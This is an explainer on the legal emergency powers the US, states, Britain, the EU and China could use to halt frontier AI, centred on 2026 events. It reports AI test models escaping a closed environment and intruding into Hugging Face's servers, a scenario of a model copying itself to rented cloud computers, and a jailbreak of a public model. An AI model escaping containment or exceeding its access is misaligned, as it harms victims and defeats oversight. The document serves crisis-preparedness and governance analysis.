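# Emergency powers over frontier AI development after a sudden crisis

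## What are emergency powers over frontier AI?

Emergency powers are legal authority to respond to an urgent threat faster or more forcefully than ordinary law allows. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Emergency powers over frontier AI are the lawful actions a government could take to restrict or stop work on those models in the hours and days after an AI disaster or near miss. In June 2026, the United States used export-control law to take two Anthropic models offline. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a review of that summer by the law firm Spencer Fane, opens with this episode.

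Only a few companies build frontier AI. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) notes that private firms make the most important decisions about frontier AI, except in China's state-directed laboratories. A government therefore knows which companies to contact, but it may struggle to act quickly enough. The European Union's AI Act took years to negotiate, while an AI incident can unfold in days. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI escaped a closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 separate actions, according to *Hugging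 Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that other incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

### A statute, a hasty law or a phone call

*National Emergency Powers* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) identifies four aspects of an emergency. It is sudden and of unknown duration. It threatens life or well-being. Someone has to recognise it as an emergency, and the US Constitution does not always settle who. Finally, it calls for immediate action that existing rules may not provide for. Deciding who recognises the emergency is especially awkward with AI, because private companies hold most of the data on what their models can do and how they fail.

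Many countries write emergency powers into their constitutions. International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a primer for constitution drafters, describes provisions that let a government limit some rights, concentrate decisions in the executive and delay elections. The US Constitution allows almost no suspension of its terms, and American presidents rely heavily on statutes. Some of these statutes can be used at any time, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prioritise and regulate the manufacture of military material. Others are dormant until the president declares a national emergency. A Senate committee counted about 470 emergency provisions in 1973, most of them dormant.

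A power already in statute is the fastest legal tool, since an official can in principle sign an order the same day. But Congress wrote many of the older laws with wars, economic slumps and labour disputes in mind, so officials have to argue that those laws cover an AI model or a data centre.

A new law can be written to fit the problem exactly, but it needs a majority, and frightened legislators may pass a broad one. Executives have sometimes acted first and obtained legal authority afterwards. In May 1861 Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army by proclamation, although the Constitution gives that power to Congress. In July he told Congress that he had trusted it to ratify his measures, "whether strictly legal or not". Congress approved the increase.

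An informal request is not a legal power, though from outside the result can look the same. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes an order, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026, that directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to models before release. Developers can decline without breaking the law. They may agree willingly, or because the same government grants their export licences and buys their products, but either way there is no binding order for a court to review.

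Even this much was hard to agree on. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that the White House called off an earlier signing about three hours before the ceremony, after a former adviser telephoned the president. They expect that without an orderly process, the response to a serious AI cyberattack will be whatever the White House improvises under pressure, which they call "a recipe for overreach". Their prediction points to the main problem with relying on goodwill, which is that the terms are still undecided when the crisis starts.

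### What a government could control

Development means training and improving a model, and deployment means making it available for use. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Running a model, which engineers call inference, takes compute, meaning chips and data centres. A government could intervene at any of these points. The table lists the controls roughly from mildest to strongest.

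| What the government controls | What the order does | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| User access | Cuts off some customers, or blocks one capability | Everyone else's use |
| Running a deployed model | Stops the company from offering the model to outsiders | Use by the company's own staff |
| Internal use | Stops the company from running the model for its own research and tests | Training of other models |
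| Training | Stops the company from building new models or improving old ones | Use of models that already exist |
| Compute | Makes data centres switch off chips or refuse service | Copies of the weights, on chips elsewhere |
| Custody of weights | Locks the weights away or hands them to the state | Copies already outside |
| The company | Puts officials in charge of the firm | Rival firms and foreign developers |

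The ranking is only approximate. Cutting off every user in the world would hurt far more people than locking up one unreleased prototype.

Much of the practical argument is about the milder powers. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) argues that, unless there is a credible risk of catastrophe, officials should try narrower remedies before a global shutdown, such as extra safeguards on the one dangerous capability. Its evidence is that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, returned with access restricted to roughly 100 vetted US institutions. Officials eventually accepted this restriction, so it could have sufficed from the start. That is a fair point, though officials in the first hours may not yet know which capability is dangerous.

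*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) separates restrictions on training, on inference and on post-training, the further tuning that follows the main training run. If a dangerous model already exists, limits on training come too late and the government has to restrict inference. A ban on large new training runs would also leave post-training and extra compute at the time of use unrestricted, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent capability gains have come increasingly from these two sources.

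A government could send an order about compute to a cloud company instead of the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The same analysis tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, so a stolen or escaped model would have plenty of other hardware to run on.

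Stopping deployment does not stop development, as the July intrusion illustrates. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of the models involved was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's later account, that this prototype was the main driver of the intrusion. An order to withdraw every public OpenAI product would have left it running. OpenAI itself chose to deactivate the prototype, encrypt it and bar researchers from it, and these steps controlled its internal use and its weights.

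Legislators differ on how much of a model's life cycle to cover. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains graded measures from throttling to shutdown, none of which mentions training. Another House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk to include harm from a model's development, storage, use or deployment.

None of these controls works well on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because no company can switch off every copy. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 estimate that the best open-weight model trailed closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. If that gap holds, an order can keep a dangerous hacking capability from the public for about half a year before open-weight models catch up.

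### Three kinds of crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues sort possible AI crises by their cause, and the cause largely decides which control is any use.

Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Suppose a small group uses a model to engineer a pathogen, which it then releases. If the group used a company's service, the company can close the group's accounts, search its records for similar users and block the capability. But if the group downloaded an open-weight model, the government has nobody it can usefully order to shut the model down.

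A malfunction causes harm that no user intended. In its extreme form, loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials would then need access to the cloud companies as well as to the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control" for worse cases, in which there is no clear path to regaining control. It judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems could not yet cause such a case. The July intrusion did not meet that standard either, but it did include one element of loss of control, an escape from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

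Gruetzemacher distinguishes two kinds of crisis that need different powers. When automated systems interact badly by accident, a circuit-breaker that trips automatically, like a trading halt on a stock exchange, may be enough. A system that works against its operators will adapt to each measure, so the response has to escalate through deliberate, authorised steps.

Another kind of crisis is the failure of systems that depend on AI. If several large providers went down at once, the banks, hospitals and food distributors that rely on their models would stop working. A shutdown order would not help, and the government would instead want to order providers to restore service or fall back on an older version. A shutdown order against a misused or runaway model could itself cause this kind of failure. It could also leave defenders without the models they need to respond to an attack. When Hugging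 Face tried to analyse the July attack with Anthropic's models, safety guardrails blocked much of the work, and the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### The seven steps of a response

Emergency planners usually divide a response into phases. China's Emergency Response Law has four, from prevention to reconstruction, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how a national standards committee has applied them to AI. A government that acts by binding order must do both legal and technical work, in seven steps: detection, attribution, decision, legal order, compliance, verification and ending.

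The developer or the victim usually detects an incident, and governments depend on one of them to report it. Reporting deadlines don't help if the developer has not noticed the incident. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report the most serious disruptions of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires one within 72 hours of a safety incident. The July intrusion lasted about four days, so a developer could meet the European deadline for a breach and still report after the intrusion had ended.

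Attribution means working out which model is responsible and who runs it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 21 July, twelve days after the attack began, OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI staff started to see signs of this over the weekend between those dates. For most of the twelve days, a government would not have known which company to give an order to, and could only have ordered every developer to stop.

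Officials must next decide whether the danger justifies an order. Acting early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Someone must be responsible for making this decision, and the order must rest on a legal power that covers the company and activity in question.

An order to shut down a model may be easy or nearly impossible to carry out, depending on where the model is running. Barnett and colleagues consider a shutdown technically straightforward if the model runs only in known data centres. They doubt that anyone could shut it down if copies have spread to personal computers. The last resorts they list for further study include shutting off parts of the electrical grid.

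Verification means checking that the company has done what the order required. It needs inspectors who understand the systems, but Wilkinson and colleagues find that regulators mostly lack the staff and compute to examine a frontier model independently.

The response also has to end, so someone must judge when the danger has passed. Gruetzemacher cautions that lifting containment before removing the threat restores the conditions that caused the trouble. A sunset clause guards against the response lasting too long by ending a power or an order on a set date unless someone renews it. For example, the Economic Stabilization Act of 1970, which let US presidents control wages and prices, expired automatically in 1974.

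One weak step can undermine an emergency response even when the other steps are strong. In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a set of crisis scenarios, and in some loss-of-control scenarios 12 of the 13 had no substitute. They did the rating themselves, covered a fifth of their full list and treat the results as tentative. But the point doesn't depend on these ratings. If it takes a week to establish who or what caused a crisis, an order that takes an hour to sign will still come a week late.

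### Focusing events and fragmentation

A crisis also changes what is politically possible. Political scientists call a sudden, visible harm a focusing event when it draws attention to a problem and makes policy change easier for a time. Attention then fades, and opponents of change regroup. Not every shock has this effect, and the result depends a good deal on which proposals had already been drafted. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), two days after OpenAI's admission. But the bill's text is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had disclosed anything, so public alarm about the intrusion cannot have prompted the drafting.

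The same shock can produce fragmentation, in which countries, parties, levels of government or companies adopt conflicting measures. One government might order a model offline while another lets data centres in its territory keep running it. In the crises that Wilkinson and colleagues studied, authority tended to concentrate temporarily in a few hands. Decisions came quickly when others accepted that authority as legitimate, but the response split or stalled when they disputed it.

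## Which emergency powers do governments already have?

Congress has never passed a law for halting an AI model, so an American official who wanted to stop one today would have to use a law on war production, trade or broadcasting. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, concludes that such laws could not support a full licensing system for frontier AI. But an emergency order only has to stop one company from doing one thing for a while, and some of these laws can do that. Events since 2024 have changed the scope of several of these powers.

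### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the armed forces could get supplies ahead of other customers. Three parts of it survive. Title I lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" and make companies accept government contracts and fill them before anyone else's. Title III lets the president fund new production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII includes powers to demand information from companies and to approve agreements among them.

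Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) does not require a declared emergency. The president only has to consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and Congress has widened the meaning of "national defense" several times. Official guidance lists cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism among the threats that Title I can address. The test is stricter for controlling how a material reaches the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough of it without real hardship for civilian buyers. AI chips might pass this test during a shortage, but a finished model probably would not, because its owner can copy it at almost no cost.

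Title I does not clearly allow the government to forbid an activity, so it would have to stop a training run indirectly. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the Commerce Department could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. The government could also claim first use of a cloud company's chips, which would push out whatever was running on them. But the institute thinks an administration is unlikely to go this far. Presidents have rarely used the allocations power since the Cold War ended. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to restrict exports of scarce masks and gloves. That order did not stop companies from making anything, and officials otherwise used Title I during COVID-19 to speed up production of masks and ventilators.

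Title VII might be more useful in the first few days. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their training runs and safety tests. Opponents objected that the Act is about "production… not restriction". The institute's memo calls this argument legally dubious, but it would carry more weight against an order to stop work than it did against a demand for information. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but section 705 remains. During the July intrusion, a demand for activity logs from every large developer might have identified OpenAI's models sooner.

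It is unclear how far the Defense Production Act applies to a model that already exists. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to obtain Anthropic's models without the company's usage limits. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the answer depends on whether the Pentagon was demanding the same product on new terms or a different product. The same question would come up in a crisis if officials demanded that a company remove a dangerous capability from a model. Doing so may require retraining, so the company could argue that the government was ordering a new product.

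The Act no longer lets the government take a company's property, such as its model weights or data centres. One of the original titles allowed this, but Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The Defense Production Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Most of it lapsed for several weeks in October and November 2025, and Congress has since extended it three times, for months at a time. The latest extension is a single sentence in a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026), which the president signed on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, so another is likely, but an AI crisis could still happen during a lapse. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could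 not issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's briefing *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act would remain in force if the act lapsed, because it is one of four sections that never expire (*Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, Congressional Research Service, 2025). It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies, which gives them a defence against antitrust suits. AI developers could use such an agreement to pause their largest training runs together. In June 2026 President Trump invoked section 708 for munitions makers (*Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war intensifies concerns*, CBS News). The official in charge said he had been working on the munitions agreement since around September, so AI companies would need to prepare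 one well before a crisis.

Recent presidents have mostly used the Act to spend money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $42 million payment in October towards a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. A pending House bill, which a committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would narrow Title I by letting the president use its priorities power only after a declaration of a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would barely delay an AI order, since a president can declare a national emergency by signing a declaration.

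### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department permanent authority to control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department can use this authority without a declared emergency. It keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that require a licence for some or all destinations. Its definition of an export can include posting non-public data on the internet or showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States.

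Commerce can also act without changing the list, by notifying one company in an "is informed" letter that it needs an export licence for a named item or activity. The letter can take effect at once. Commerce can send one when it finds that an activity may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to certain military uses, and it does not publish these letters. In August 2022 it sent one to the chip maker Nvidia, which then needed a licence to sell certain advanced chips to China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that this Act was the most likely basis for the June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

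The main attraction is speed, because Commerce does not have to publish a draft or invite comments. The Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the statute that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court, although a company can still raise constitutional objections. Anyone who wilfully defies an order risks up to 20 years in prison.

The Act works best on chips. After Commerce restricted exports of Nvidia's leading chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed versions that complied with the rules. A year later Commerce banned those too, with a few days' notice. But the Act gives Commerce no way to switch off chips in a Texas data centre, because they aren't being exported.

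For the same reason, Commerce cannot directly forbid American engineers to train a model or American customers to use one. It can exclude foreigners from both, which may cut off American users too if a company cannot tell them from its foreign ones. A training run would also suffer if the company had to keep its foreign researchers away from the weights, though a company with enough American staff could continue.

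The US government's power to control model weights is less settled. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most capable closed models on the export control list, in a wider rule on AI exports. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Weights that a company has already published generally fall outside export controls. An order against publishing new weights might violate the First Amendment, since courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the government may have a stronger case with weights than with encryption software, because weights control what a computer does and humans cannot read them.

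### Emergency economic powers

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring a national emergency. A declaration lets the president use powers in many other statutes, most often the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). According to the Institute for Law & AI, IEEPA was the sole or main statute in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the 1976 Act.

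The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) sets out how the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) works. To use it, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States, and declare a national emergency. The president can then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has any interest. A declaration lasts a year, and the president can keep renewing it. Congress can end it early only by passing a resolution, which the president can veto. The first IEEPA emergency, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, is still in effect.

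These powers are strong against a foreign developer. The president could forbid American companies to buy its services, host its models or rent it chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under IEEPA that would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who were training powerful models. The rule relied on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. A standing emergency like this lets the government act faster in a crisis because the president doesn't have to declare a new one first.

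IEEPA is poorly suited to an accident that starts in the United States, because the statute requires the threat to have a foreign source. The July intrusion, for example, began inside an American company. Officials could argue that American developers' foreign investors and customers satisfy the statute's broad "any interest" wording, but a foreign shareholder does not make the source of the threat foreign. The government would have a much stronger case if foreign spies had stolen the weights.

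IEEPA also exempts personal communications and "informational materials", such as books and films. The Institute for Law & AI considers it uncertain whether sending model weights overseas would count as either.

### Closing communications networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (section 606 in the US Code) comes closer than any other federal law to letting the government shut down communications. The government can close or take over radio stations if the president proclaims a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. It can close wire networks only if the president proclaims a war or a threat of war. It must compensate the owners in both cases.

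Data centres mostly connect to the outside world by cable, so officials would naturally look to the power over wire networks. A runaway model or a criminal group would not trigger that power unless the president could plausibly proclaim a threat of war. The power over radio has a looser trigger. It also covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation across a wide band of frequencies, as almost any computer does, but only if they are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. Congress added this clause in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers would steer by American radio signals. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the clause could conceivably cover servers and data centres, but doubts that a president will try to use it that way.

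Even a lawful order under section 706 might not be enough. Cutting a data centre's connection would shut out its users and might stop a model from copying itself elsewhere, but a training run could continue inside the building.

### The steel mills case

A president might act without a suitable statute, as Harry Truman did in April 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and Truman feared a shortage of weapons. He ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The order cited no specific statute. The companies sued, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that such an order required authority from Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman had neither.

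Congress had provided other tools. The Defense Production Act still had its requisition procedure at the time, but the government thought it too slow for the crisis. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let a court delay a strike for 80 days. While drafting that law, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants during labour disputes but decided against it.

Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion than on Black's. Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories. When Congress has authorised an action, the president's power is at its greatest, and the action is hard to challenge in court. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events as much as on legal theory. When the president acts against the will of Congress, presidential power is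 "at its lowest ebb", and a court will uphold the action only if the Constitution gives the president that power and Congress cannot take it away. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category.

An export-control letter that fits the 2018 Act would have the backing of Congress. An order to stop a domestic training run, with no statute authorizing it, would probably fall in the zone of twilight. Judges might let it stand in the hours after a deadly attack but be much less willing to do so a month later. The president's legal position could weaken if Congress debated a shutdown power and voted it down, as it did with plant seizures in 1947. Lawmakers who support such a power take a small legal risk if they force a vote they expect to lose. A bill that never gets a vote would matter much less, since courts rarely infer much from one.

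### The 2026 tariff ruling

President Trump used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from all trading partners, relying on the power to "regulate … importation". In February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources* that these words do not authorise tariffs. IEEPA uses nine verbs to describe the president's powers, from "investigate" to "prohibit", and none refers to raising revenue.

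This leaves IEEPA's power to impose outright bans largely intact. The majority gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the statute's verbs allow. An order forbidding a foreign company to sell access to its model in the United States would rest on the ordinary meaning of "prohibit." A special fee on foreign AI services would be much harder to defend in court.

Inventive readings of other statutes now look riskier. Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine, which holds that a president who claims a vast power must point to clear authorisation from Congress. They cited the lack of precedent for the tariffs, the breadth of the claimed power and the amount of money at stake. Using the word "allocate" to justify licensing training runs, or closing data centres by classing them as navigational aids, would have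 the same weaknesses. The three justices also rejected the government's argument that emergency statutes should be exempt from the doctrine, quoting Jackson's warning from the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

Only three justices joined that part of the opinion, so it does not bind lower courts. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case. That approach offers little help to a government relying on weak statutory text, and it would probably defeat the navigational-aid argument too. The main dissent wanted an exception for foreign affairs, which would not help the government defend an order against an American company's domestic work. Officials therefore have a legal incentive to describe an AI danger as foreign, even when it began in the United States. They also have a reason to keep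 orders narrow, because a two-week suspension of one model is much harder to portray as a major question than a halt to all frontier training.

Court rulings may come too late to matter, whichever way they go. The tariffs began in early 2025 and stayed in effect for about a year because the lower courts put their own rulings on hold, according to a Congressional Research Service summary (2026). Even in the much faster steel case, the government kept the mills for nearly eight weeks. A month-long AI shutdown order could end before the Supreme Court heard the case.

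### State governors

A governor may have broader emergency powers inside one state than the president has across the country. States can regulate for public safety in general, while the federal government needs a specific source of authority. Every state also has a disaster statute, and many of these cover man-made events. Texas's definition of a disaster includes "any natural or man-made cause" and lists a cybersecurity event as an example. California law lists cyberterrorism among the conditions that can justify a state of emergency.

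During a declared emergency, the governor of California can exercise all of the state's regulatory power over the affected area and can commandeer private property, as long as the state pays for it. The governor of Texas can also commandeer property, and a declaration there lasts 30 days unless the governor renews it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California officials could serve an order on either company on the day of a declaration. Texas officials could serve orders on the state's large data centres.

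A governor's power ends at the state line, but a model may run in many states at once. The company could shift the work elsewhere, or ask a federal court to find that the order burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with federal law. A judge might also doubt that a training run which has not yet hurt anyone is a disaster, though the Texas statute covers an "imminent threat" of severe damage. Legislatures have become warier of these powers since COVID-19. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited a governor's disaster declaration to 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and there are proposals to limit governors' powers further.

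### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain has a much more general power. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 applies when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to money, food, energy, communications or health services, so most serious AI disasters would qualify. The power also covers emergencies that are about to happen. To use it, ministers must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law may be too slow or too weak.

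The government can then make emergency regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. They can ban an activity, requisition or destroy property and create new offences. A minister could use them to stop a training run at a London laboratory, close a data centre or order staff to secure a model's weights. The regulations must be proportionate, and they cannot amend the Human Rights Act or impose prison terms longer than three months. They lapse after 30 days, or seven days after Parliament receives them if it has not approved them by then.

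British ministers have been reluctant to use this power. They did not use Part 2 even for COVID-19, relying instead on public health law and a new Coronavirus Act that Parliament passed in under a week. The larger problem for AI is that most frontier developers are American, and British regulations could block a foreign model's sale in Britain without affecting the model itself.

The European Union has a power written specifically for AI. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The power has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission can use it without a declared emergency, as long as the measure is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses the request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever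 is higher.

Article 93 is a tool for supervising a market, and it may be slow for an emergency. The Commission can begin by evaluating the model and holding a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before a decision, although the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. The AI Act also excludes research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so the Commission could not have used Article 93 to stop the unreleased OpenAI prototype that drove the July intrusion. If such a model were running on a member state's territory, that state would have to rely on its own emergency laws.

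China's Emergency Response Law, which the national legislature revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to public order. Local and national governments decide for themselves when a sudden event is serious enough to use the law's powers, which include closing premises, ordering businesses to suspend work and requisitioning equipment. These powers would cover a data centre or a laboratory, and a Chinese company would be unlikely to overturn an order in court.

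The registration rules make such an order easier to target. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulator therefore knows who runs each major public chatbot, and it can suspend a service for serious violations. The rules do not apply to research models that the public cannot use. For an unreleased model, officials would have to rely on the emergency law or on informal influence over the company.

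### Which powers reach which targets

The table compares the powers by what each could stop or control. Several entries depend on legal arguments that no court has tested.

| Power | Training run | Deployed model | Chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Indirectly, by taking over chips or putting other work first | Doubtful | Yes, through priorities and perhaps allocations | No power to seize them since 1953 |
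| Export Control Reform Act | Only by excluding foreign staff | Yes, for foreign users | Yes, for exports | Yes, for transfers to foreigners, but not once published |
| IEEPA | Foreign customers' runs on American clouds | Foreign companies' models, if the threat comes from abroad | Deals with a foreign party | Uncertain |
| Communications Act, section 706 | No | By cutting network links, in war or under threat of war | Doubtful | No |
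| State disaster statutes | Possibly, within the state | Possibly, within the state | Yes, by commandeering data centres in the state | Possibly, for copies in the state |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Yes, in Britain | Yes, in Britain | Yes, in Britain | Yes, for copies in Britain |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | No | Yes, on the EU market | No | Can halt distribution, but not delete copies users already hold |
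| China's emergency law and AI rules | Yes, under the emergency law | Yes, under either | Yes, by requisition | Probably, under the emergency law |

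## How did the United States use its powers over AI models in 2026?

Export control is the only one of these powers that the federal government publicly used to take an AI model offline in 2026. It did so once, against Anthropic, and lifted the controls after 18 days. For the rest of the year, officials relied mostly on requests to companies that knew about the action against Anthropic.

### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

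In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company did not release it publicly but offered it to 12 American technology and financial firms, through a programme called Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more American software companies joined, and that the administration then approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute. By early June the National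 Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls.

The White House had meanwhile chosen a voluntary approach. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking ability and the framework for early access. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The framework would give officials up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer released it to other trusted partners, whom officials and developers would choose together.

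The order also says that nothing in this section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops agencies from using the order as a source of licensing power, but another clause preserves whatever powers they already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

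### The events of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of its new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

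Accounts of the next day conflict. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration spent hours early that Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

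Spencer Fane and others describe the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the letter. According to the Anthropic source's timeline, however, the deadline had passed almost three hours before the letter came. The difference matters for anyone planning to handle a crisis by telephone, because Anthropic did not give in to an oral ultimatum but complied within five hours of receiving a written order backed by criminal penalties.

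Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Americans could still use both, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. One of the models, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, became unavailable on a Friday night without warning. The people who lost access included security teams in the United States and allied countries who were using it for defence.

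The shutdown came little more than a day after Amazon's call. Few regulators could act that quickly, though the conditions were unusually favourable. The government knew which company to contact, the models ran on servers that Anthropic could control, and Anthropic obeyed.

### An untested legal theory

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the 2018 Act, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets it require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

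The law firm said several parts of this were new. Commerce had never before treated remote use as an export or a model itself as controlled technology. Even the abandoned Biden rule covered only weights. A customer who types questions into Fable 5 never receives a copy of the weights, and Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The letter also applied to every foreign person in the world, although the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries.

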